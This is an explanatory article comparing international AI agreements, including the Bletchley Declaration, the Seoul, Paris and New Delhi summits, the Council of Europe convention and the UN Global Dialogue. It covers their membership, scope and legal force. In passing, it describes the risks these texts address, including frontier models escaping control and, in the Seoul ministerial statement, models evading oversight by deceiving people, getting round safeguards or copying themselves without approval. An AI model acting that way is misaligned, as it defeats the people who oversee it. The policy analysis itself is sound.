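# Why international AI agreements differ in scope and membership: the Bletchley Declaration, the United Nations process and other multilateral efforts

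## What these agreements are and how they can be compared

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments, and sometimes companies, set out common aims or rules for developing and using the technology. Governments have made many of them since 2023, and two cases show how much they vary in membership and scope. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed the Bletchley Declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. Its programme of work concerns the risks of the most advanced AI models. In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Their much broader agenda covered economic opportunity, the gap between countries with and without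 AI capacity, safety, and human rights.

Many other texts lie between these two. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital, in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), counted more than 50 active international initiatives on AI, nearly a quarter of them inside the United Nations (UN) system. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this kind of arrangement a "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping bodies and agreements with different members and tasks and no hierarchy among them.

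The agreements can be compared by scope, membership and depth. Scope is the range of systems, risks and uses (civilian or military) that an agreement covers, and the actions it calls for. Membership is the states and other bodies that have signed, endorsed, joined or voted for it. Depth is how much it requires of its members beyond what they would have done anyway.

### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

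Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of "today's most advanced models". These include foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and then put to many uses. The definition also covers narrow systems, built for one kind of task, if they have harmful abilities at that level. "Today" could mean November 2023, a bar that a great many models have since passed, or the present day, in which case the bar rises with each new release. The second reading is more useful because it keeps attention on models whose abilities nobody has yet had time to study.

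The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It also distinguishes deliberate misuse from problems of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. These risks cross borders in different ways. An attacker can use a model from one country, work from another and break into computers in several more. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the infection can spread to other countries. In biotechnology, the danger is hard to separate from the benefit. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that the AI-driven protein folding used in drug discovery can also be used to develop bioweapons. A system that escaped its operators' control could act over networks that already connect most countries.

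The developers, by contrast, are concentrated in a few places. Kerry and colleagues judged that, at least up to the end of 2024, only a small number of countries and large companies had the money and data to build such models. Computing power was similarly concentrated in 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries combined. Supercomputers are an imperfect proxy for the ability to build a frontier model, and Kerry and colleagues allowed that success with open models, such as China's DeepSeek R1, could change where such models are developed.

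The Carnegie Endowment observes that although few countries develop AI models, they cannot easily keep many of those models within their borders. Only a few governments can therefore act on frontier models where they are developed, but nearly every government has to deal with their effects. An agreement misses many of the developers if it leaves out the United States or China, but limiting it to those two would exclude most of the people at risk.

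### Legal forms

An agreement's title does not show its legal force. AI texts that create no legal duty have been called "compact", "principles", "code of conduct" and "recommendation". Four forms of agreement matter for the comparison.

A declaration is a political statement that governments endorse. It needs no parliamentary approval and courts cannot enforce it, so a government that endorses it and then does nothing breaks no law and risks only embarrassment. The wording usually gives governments discretion as well. At Bletchley, they undertook to build safety policies while "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that their approaches might differ. Declarations by much larger groups are not binding either. When 86 countries and two international organisations signed a statement in New Delhi in February 2026, The Brussels Times noted in *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign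 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* that it contained no binding commitments.

A General Assembly resolution is a decision of the UN body in which each of the 193 member states has one vote. On subjects such as AI, resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states. Within the UN, however, the Assembly can set up bodies and give them work, as it did when it established the Global Dialogue through Resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 text on digital cooperation, "the first universal agreement on AI governance". "Universal" refers to the compact's membership, and the compact is not legally binding.

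A convention is a treaty, and it becomes binding on a state in stages. A government first signs, which signals that it means to join and obliges it only not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, but the treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, which can take years. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's rules require five signatories to ratify it, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends, so a fifth ratification on 15 January would bring it into force on 1 May. In October 2026, the record in the Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe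 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, was therefore not yet in force.

A state that ratifies the convention can still choose whether to apply its principles to private companies or take other suitable measures to the same end. Norway declared that it would apply the principles, and Ukraine that it would take other measures. The preamble, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, also allows for further instruments on specific issues, which is what "framework" means in the title.

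A company commitment is a promise by a developer, usually made at the request of governments. It places no duty on any state, and a government cannot compel the company to keep it unless a law or contract backs it. Its advantage is that it applies to the organisations that train the models. Governments and companies can also appear in the same text. On 2 November 2023 the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) recorded the outcome of a session with leaders of ten countries, the EU and ten named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By contrast, the governments of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers to carry out.

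Binding texts are rare. Among the state-led initiatives it mapped, Global Partners Digital found only two, the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act, that aimed to set binding rules across borders. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this to the effort needed to negotiate and ratify treaties. In March 2024 it expected that negotiating and ratifying them would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It predicted that governments would start with non-binding principles, which existing or new organisations could gradually absorb into their work. The state of the Council of Europe convention more than two years later fits this prediction well.

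### Four ways of becoming a member

For some agreements, a host government picks the subject, chooses whom to invite and offers them a text, as the United Kingdom did at Bletchley. The host can invite a different group when the subject changes. China was among the countries that agreed the declaration on 1 November 2023, but it is not among the governments named in the next day's statement on safety testing. The Carnegie Endowment considers this selectivity a strength because organisers can choose participants according to the issue, the participants' abilities and the political situation. But a state that is not invited has no say in the text, however much the subject concerns it.

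Membership can also follow from belonging to an existing organisation. The G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe all chose their members before they took up AI, and for other reasons. Non-members may still take part in the talks. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, but this did not make them G7 members.

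Every UN member state may attend the Global Dialogue without an invitation. A UN release, carried by IT-Online as *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), stresses that developing countries (low- and middle-income states) take part with full standing and not as observers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three international lawyers for EJIL: Talk!, calls the Dialogue the first universal forum on AI governance under a General Assembly mandate and contrasts it with the "comparatively exclusive" G7, G20 and OECD. Equal standing is formal, however, and does not give a small delegation the staff or technical knowledge of a large one.

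The last way to join is to sign an existing agreement that is still open to new signatories. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, gained ten partners at a single meeting in June 2026.

One agreement can use several routes in turn. The Council of Europe convention began within an existing organisation, whose 46 members drafted it with the EU and 11 other states, as TRT World reported in *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Canada, Japan, Uruguay and the United States have signed it. Once it is in force, countries from anywhere in the world will be able to join by the fourth route.

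### Five questions for every agreement

The same five questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who convened it?
2. Who could join?
3. Who did join, and by what date?
4. What does it cover?
5. What does it require?

The convenor matters because it sets the subject before the other participants arrive, and this explains much of the difference in scope between the Bletchley summit and the UN General Assembly's Dialogue. Britain called the summit to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The General Assembly's mandate, as quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, was for discussions that help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides.

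It is easy to confuse the states that could take part with those that did. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN member states met in Geneva, EJIL: Talk! gives a figure of nearly 170 states, and the UN counted 163 delegations. The figure of 193 fits the number of states entitled to attend. Attendance is weaker evidence of support than a signature, since a delegation may come to object.

Confusion over membership can be much worse with treaties. Kerry and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that 46 member states and 36 others had signed the Council of Europe convention. The treaty record shows 11 signatures at that date, including the EU's. A membership count therefore needs a date and a description of what the members did (attended, endorsed, signed or ratified).

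Judging an agreement's scope requires reading the whole text, because the same word can cover different subjects. Global Partners Digital found that "safety" at the UK summit referred to advanced systems that might escape human control, whereas for the Partnership on AI, an industry-led body, it meant harms already under way, such as discrimination and surveillance. An agreement may also mention many subjects that its planned work doesn't cover. The Bletchley Declaration refers to privacy, bias, health, education and the needs of developing countries, but the agenda it sets for its members covers only frontier AI. A count of topics would class the declaration as broad, but its narrower agenda is the better guide to what governments have taken on.

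The last question is how deep an agreement is, and a binding agreement is not necessarily deeper than a voluntary one. A useful test is whether a state could comply by carrying on as before. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the principles to private companies through its AI Act, which it had passed in 2024. That part of the treaty therefore added little to the law the EU already had. A company's voluntary promise to run expensive tests or hold back a dangerous model could change behaviour more, if the company kept it.

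### Timeline

The main agreements up to July 2026 came in the following order. Three international calls on AI safety followed later in the year.

| Date | Agreement | Membership or participation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD members and several other states |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 member states, by the Carnegie Endowment's count |
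| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | The G7, for use by AI developers |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand from 23 October 2024 |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the EU and ten named companies |
| March 2024 | US-led General Assembly resolution on AI | General Assembly, by consensus |
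| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention (text adopted) | 21 signatories and one ratification in October 2026, per the Dutch Treaty Database |
| July 2024 | China-led General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | General Assembly, by consensus |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | General Assembly |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Summit participants; the United States declined to sign, per The Brussels Times |
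| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | General Assembly, by consensus, per the United Nations |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica declaration | 24 signatories after the June 2026 meeting, per Tanner and colleagues |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit statement | 86 countries and two international organisations that month, per The Brussels Times |
| June 2026 | G7 declarations at Évian | The G7 |
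| June 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | The United States and 34 other countries, per Tanner and colleagues |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance (a meeting) | Delegations from 163 countries, per the United Nations |
| July 2026 | Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatory countries, per Tanner and colleagues |

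## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

### How Britain chose the guests

The British government deliberately kept the summit at Bletchley Park small. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described a meeting of about 100 people, drawn from "a small number of countries", academics, companies and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject. Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representatives for the summit, began talks with governments and leading AI companies in early September 2023, two months before it opened. The old code-breaking centre also had limited room. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, called this a "downside of Bletchley Park" in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), though he thought it had made his department more disciplined about the guests and the agenda. About 150 representatives came, according to the chair's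 summary that the government published afterwards.

Prior thought about AI is a loose test for choosing governments, and it does not explain why some qualified and others did not. It is also hard to establish which states Britain did not invite, because a state missing from the list of confirmed attendees may have declined an invitation or never received one. That list, a second page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, names 27 governments besides the British one. The evidence is best for the EU. By 7 September only six of its 27 members had received invitations, according to a report in the start-up publication Sifted that UKTN cited: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The same six appear on the final list. The other 21 had to rely on the European Commission to speak for them. UKTN also expected South Africa to attend, but neither South Africa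 nor Russia is on the list.

The summit's documents differ slightly on who took part. New Zealand confirmed its attendance but joined the declaration only a year later. Chile is among the signatories but not the confirmed guests. Mexico is on neither list, but the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a statement from the second day, includes it among the countries represented at Bletchley.

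### The dispute over China

The invitation to China caused much of the controversy before the summit. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed it in September 2023, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation. HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative members of parliament wanted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to formally classify China as a threat. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. She added that similar concerns had contributed to Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks.

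Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Camrose told UKTN that he would have been much more concerned if the world's second-largest AI power had been absent. Truss's objection concerned China's aims, whereas the ministers were concerned with how much of the problem an agreement would cover. Both sides could be right, since a state with hostile aims may still build models whose failures harm other countries. Two days before the summit opened, Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) accepted that it could help Britain assert itself in AI governance but warned that this required a delicate approach to China.

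The government compromised by dividing the programme. On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and China agreed to the declaration. The second day was for a smaller group. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had explained that "like-minded countries" would hold some sessions together and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that China's science ministry later said Wu had also attended the second day, although Britain had not listed him and he did not appear in the group photograph. The common account that Britain shut China out of the second day may therefore be wrong. However, China did not support that day's statement on testing AI models, and its ministry declined to say why. Sunak told reporters that events had refuted both those who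 opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything. He was right about the declaration, but the testing statement was more practical.

### The signatories

The published text lists the countries "represented", and ministers soon called them signatories. The table groups them by region and marks the developing countries, using the World Bank's income groups at the time.

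| Region | Signatories on 1 November 2023 | Developing countries among them |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom; also the EU | Ukraine |
| Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | China, India, Indonesia, Philippines |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Türkiye |
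| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| North America | Canada, United States | None |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile | Brazil |
| Oceania | Australia (New Zealand joined later) | None |

Ten of the 28 countries were developing countries. China fits poorly in that group because its AI industry is far larger than those of the other nine. Rwanda was the only low-income country. A week after the summit, a minister told the UK Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. That description is fair, but it depends heavily on China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. Most African and Latin American governments had no part in the declaration.

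Few of the 28 countries that signed the declaration had a frontier developer of their own. The chair's summary lists seven leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, under an American parent company, and the other six had theirs in the United States. By that list, only the United Kingdom and the United States were home to a frontier developer. The testing statement also includes Mistral AI, which would add France, and counting Alibaba and Tencent, which both attended the summit, would add China. Even then, 24 of the governments were agreeing an approach to models built by companies in other countries.

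### What the text covers

The declaration's definition of frontier AI, by comparison with "today's most advanced models", came almost word for word from the British government's preparatory papers. One of these, by the UK's Government Office for Science, added that in October 2023 the term mainly meant foundation models built from huge neural networks with a transformer architecture, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (GO-Science, 2023). The declaration omits this detail, which keeps the definition from going out of date if developers change their methods. But it also contains no measure, such as a quantity of computing power or a test score, that would let a regulator decide whether a particular model counts. The lack of a measure does little harm in a declaration that imposes no duties, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty.

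The governments attributed the risks of misuse and loss of control partly to the fact that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities and so could not easily predict them. The declaration gives disinformation less prominence than cybersecurity and biotechnology, treating it as an existing risk that frontier systems may amplify. Its wording on control is milder than that of the British papers. The introduction to the summit had a category called "loss of control risks", but the governments settled on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

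The strongest sentence in the declaration states that the models' most significant capabilities have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". By endorsing the declaration, the United States, China and the EU jointly acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe, even if no one intended it. The sentence includes no probability or date, and the declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

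The agenda for frontier risks is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them as capabilities grow. Each country is also to build its own "risk-based policies". The governments suggested that these might include more transparency from private developers, ways of measuring what models can do, tools for safety testing, and more expertise in the public sector. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety. The joint work is therefore mostly scientific, while regulation stays with national governments. The governments said that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for monitoring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

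The declaration addresses developing countries mainly in one sentence. In it, the governments noted the importance of bridging the digital divide, the gap in access to digital technology between and within countries. They also welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and use AI for sustainable growth. The sentence includes no money, programme or responsible body, and capacity-building is not on the declaration's two-item agenda. Separately, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million collaboration at Bletchley to support responsible AI in Africa. According to the chair's summary, participants acknowledged that developing countries may lack the technology needed to build AI yet feel its effects strongly. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that China's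 delegation called for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance.

### What the text leaves out

The declaration does not mention military uses of AI, so governments could sign it without saying anything about the systems their own armed forces were developing. According to the chair's summary, military uses were not the main subject of discussion on either day of the summit, although Britain and other countries welcomed a separate summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted in February 2023.

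Like other declarations, the Bletchley Declaration sets no duties, and its main verbs are "resolve", "affirm", "welcome" and "encourage". The only future action with a date is another meeting, planned for 2024. The declaration does not require governments to report on what they have done, and it gives no body the power to check governments or developers. A signatory that wanted to know whether another was testing dangerous models would have to ask, and would have no way under the declaration to verify the answer.

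Some participants wanted considerably stronger measures than the declaration contains. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others proposed that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, either for all current models or once a model reached a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. The chair's summary compares such thresholds to "gates" that a model must pass through. Another proposal was for governments to test models early in training. Participants deferred all of these ideas to later summits, so the declaration reflects what 28 governments could agree on in November 2023.

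### The argument over present harms

Critics attacked the summit's scope before it began. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human-rights groups, sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) argues that the summit marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. In the letter, which UNI Global Union reproduced in part, the signatories called the summit a "closed-door event" that concentrated on speculation about remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. Amnesty International (2023) similarly argued that the agenda favoured the technology industry over people whose rights AI systems were already harming.

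Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, applied the criticism to developing countries and other places outside the main centres of AI. In a post for the London School of Economics, he described a planned Google data centre in Santiago, Chile, which residents opposed because they expected it to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. He also cited workers in Kenya who were paid less than two dollars an hour to label AI training data, some of it disturbing. These examples are awkward for the organisers because the harms come from producing AI, including the most advanced kind, but fall outside the summit's two categories, misuse and loss of control.

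The organisers answered that other bodies were already dealing with the wider harms and that Britain did not want to duplicate their work. The introduction to the summit describes misinformation, bias and mass automation as real problems, but leaves them to national governments and to existing international work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that promotes responsible use of the technology. This is a reasonable defence of a two-day meeting, and the risks of frontier models had no forum of their own. It is a weaker answer to Lehuedé, because most developing countries belonged to none of the four organisations, so most of the countries he had in mind would be absent from the discussions there.

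Clifford answered the charge that the summit favoured large companies by saying that a summit "narrowly focused on frontier risk" should invite the firms building the most powerful models. He denied that it would let them "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller competitors, as Tech Monitor reported. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 20 of the 40 industry organisations on the guest list had their headquarters in the United States. Critics suspected that attention to future dangers might help the companies, either by sparing them rules on the products they were already selling or by producing safety rules so costly that only large companies could meet them. The declaration did neither, because it imposed no rules.

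The Bletchley summit gave some time to present harms. The guest list includes well-known critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. One roundtable on the first day dealt with crime, elections and inequality. In its published summary of that discussion, the UK government (2023) called the societal risks of frontier AI an "existential threat" to democracy, a phrase usually reserved for more extreme scenarios. Many participants wanted governments to tackle current harms as urgently as frontier risks, but this view did not affect the declaration's two-item agenda. The critics were therefore right that present harms had a lower priority, although this does not show that the summit caused governments to do less about them elsewhere.

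The narrow focus also has a political explanation. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) argues that vague long-term risks may be easier for many countries to unite around than disputes about misinformation, copyright or elections. If so, the focus that critics disliked helped persuade both China and the United States to sign. A simpler explanation for their agreement is that the declaration required almost nothing of its signatories. One summit is not enough to tell which factor mattered more, and both may have been necessary.

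### The first AI safety institutes

Most of the institutions associated with the Bletchley Declaration came from separate decisions made around the same time. Sunak announced the UK AI Safety Institute on 26 October, before the summit opened. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that it grew out of an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) described the change as a move to a more permanent structure. The institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models that companies planned to release in 2024. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American institute at the summit. Other governments followed, and the institutes later formed an international network.

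The testing statement of 2 November gave the institutes practical work to do. In it, ten governments and the EU planned to evaluate frontier models before and after release, with particular attention to national security and public safety. The participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The governments also planned to share results with countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". None of the ten was a developing country. The participants said they would look to help developing countries build testing capabilities, but in the meantime those countries would depend on what the testing governments chose to tell them.

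### The International AI Safety Report

On 2 November the countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it and agreed to provide its secretariat. The report was only to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models and identify where more was needed, without producing new findings or recommending policies.

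An Expert Advisory Panel with representatives from countries at the summit and other partner countries was to advise the report's writers. By November 2025 the panel had members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Panel members gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorsed any particular regulation. A government could therefore nominate a member without accepting any policy recommendation. This helps to explain how governments with opposing policies could support the same report, but it also means their support does not show that they agreed on policy.

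The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and the panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The edition reported that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected and that evidence for several risks had grown substantially. It concluded that methods for managing those risks were improving but still insufficient.

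The United Kingdom, China and the EU were among the backers of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, had supported the previous edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed. China had stayed out of the testing statement in 2023 but still supported the scientific work that began at Bletchley.

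## The later AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in May 2024, France the third in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026. By the end of May 2026, 90 states and the EU had endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with 28 countries and the EU for the Bletchley Declaration. The subject had widened from the risks of frontier AI to the spread and use of AI in general. Governments described frontier risk more precisely at Seoul than at Bletchley, gave it a few lines at Paris and left it out at New Delhi.

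### Seoul, May 2024: the leaders and the ministers

Yoon Suk-yeol, then South Korea's president, wanted a wider agenda than Bletchley's. In his opening remarks, he proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). Governments then agreed on two texts on successive days, with different participants and very different content.

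Ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration of 21 May. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists the countries as the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. None of the ten was a developing country, although the leaders recognised that AI would affect all states and undertook to bring a wide range of participants into their discussions. The declaration covers frontier AI only briefly, recognising the "particular responsibility" of the organisations that develop and deploy it and supporting the work of AI safety institutes. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, sets out the plan for cooperation between the institutes that led to the Network.

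Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the second text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, on 22 May. The list of countries is close to Bletchley's, but without Brazil, China and Ireland and with Mexico and New Zealand added. Nine of the 27 were developing countries. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Seoul only 11 signatories and calls them mostly Western. That is correct for the leaders' text but leaves out the ministerial statement.

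The ministers' statement is also the more important of the two for frontier risk. The Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophic harm without specifying which model abilities could cause it. The ministers described two. One was the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. On evading oversight, the statement refers to a model's "capability or propensity", so it covers what a system tends to do as well as what it could do if asked.

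The ministers also took up capability thresholds, which participants at Bletchley had discussed and put off. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They recognised a growing role for themselves in promoting outside evaluation of potentially dangerous models developed in their own countries.

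The ministers accepted a role in setting up risk-management frameworks only for frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that a developer uses only internally. The weapons passage covers help to non-state actors but not what a government might do with the same model. Still, the statement was the first text in the series that a government could have used to start writing a test for a dangerous model.

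### The companies' commitments and China's part in them

The third Seoul text came from AI companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. Nine were American, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

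Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese signatory to any of the main Seoul texts. China itself joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement, so its formal role in the summit was much smaller than at Bletchley. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both attended Bletchley, were not among the companies that signed in May 2024.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models and at what level a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". A developer that reached its threshold would therefore have to give up a product, which it would probably not have done otherwise. No government accepted so demanding a commitment at any of the four summits.

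But the companies set their own thresholds. They agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but the press release describes no outside body that would decide whether a company had crossed its threshold. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting its threshold high. The promise was also not entirely new for some signatories. OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed out that the company had adopted its Preparedness Framework, a document of this kind, the year before. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

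The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. CSIS reports that many had done so by then, which makes this one of the few promises in the series with a deadline and a visible result. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further organisations added in an update of 7 February 2025. None of the firms presented its framework at the Paris summit itself. According to CSIS, they talked about innovation and showed new products there instead.

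### Paris, February 2025: from safety to action

France changed the name, size and subject of the event. It hosted the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 representatives at Britain's AI Safety Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investment. CSIS reports that France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector over the following years. CSIS thinks the larger gathering helped France attract investment but made consensus much harder to reach.

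The summit's main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, covers only civilian uses of AI. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces it in full. The statement's priorities include wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and closer international cooperation. Alongside the statement, nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and India, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest by helping with data, computing power and training. The participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and planned a network of observatories on AI and work.

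The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The risk they undertook to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The word "safe" appears elsewhere as one of several qualities that AI should have. The statement doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or capability thresholds, so it omits the proposals that ministers had hoped to bring to France.

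This disappointed many who had welcomed Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Experts still actively discussed frontier risk at the roughly 100 side events, where Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, but the governments' joint text no longer reflected their work.

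Counts of the signatories differ. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, and CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs. The list that Digital Watch published has 73 entries, but Estonia appears twice and the later entries include the UN, other international bodies, research institutes, advocacy groups and the company Hugging Face. With Estonia counted once, the list names 57 states, including China, as well as the executive commissions of the EU and the African Union.

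The Paris statement was about inclusion, but developing countries made up a smaller share of its signatories than at Bletchley. By the World Bank's income groups, they were 17 of the 57 states in Paris, about 30 per cent, and ten of 28 at Bletchley, about 36 per cent. The main reason is that all 27 EU members signed individually in Paris, whereas Britain had brought only six of them to Bletchley.

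### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The two governments that had done most to start the series did not sign in Paris. Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it. Britain also thought the text did not sufficiently address the harder questions AI raises for national security. It did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

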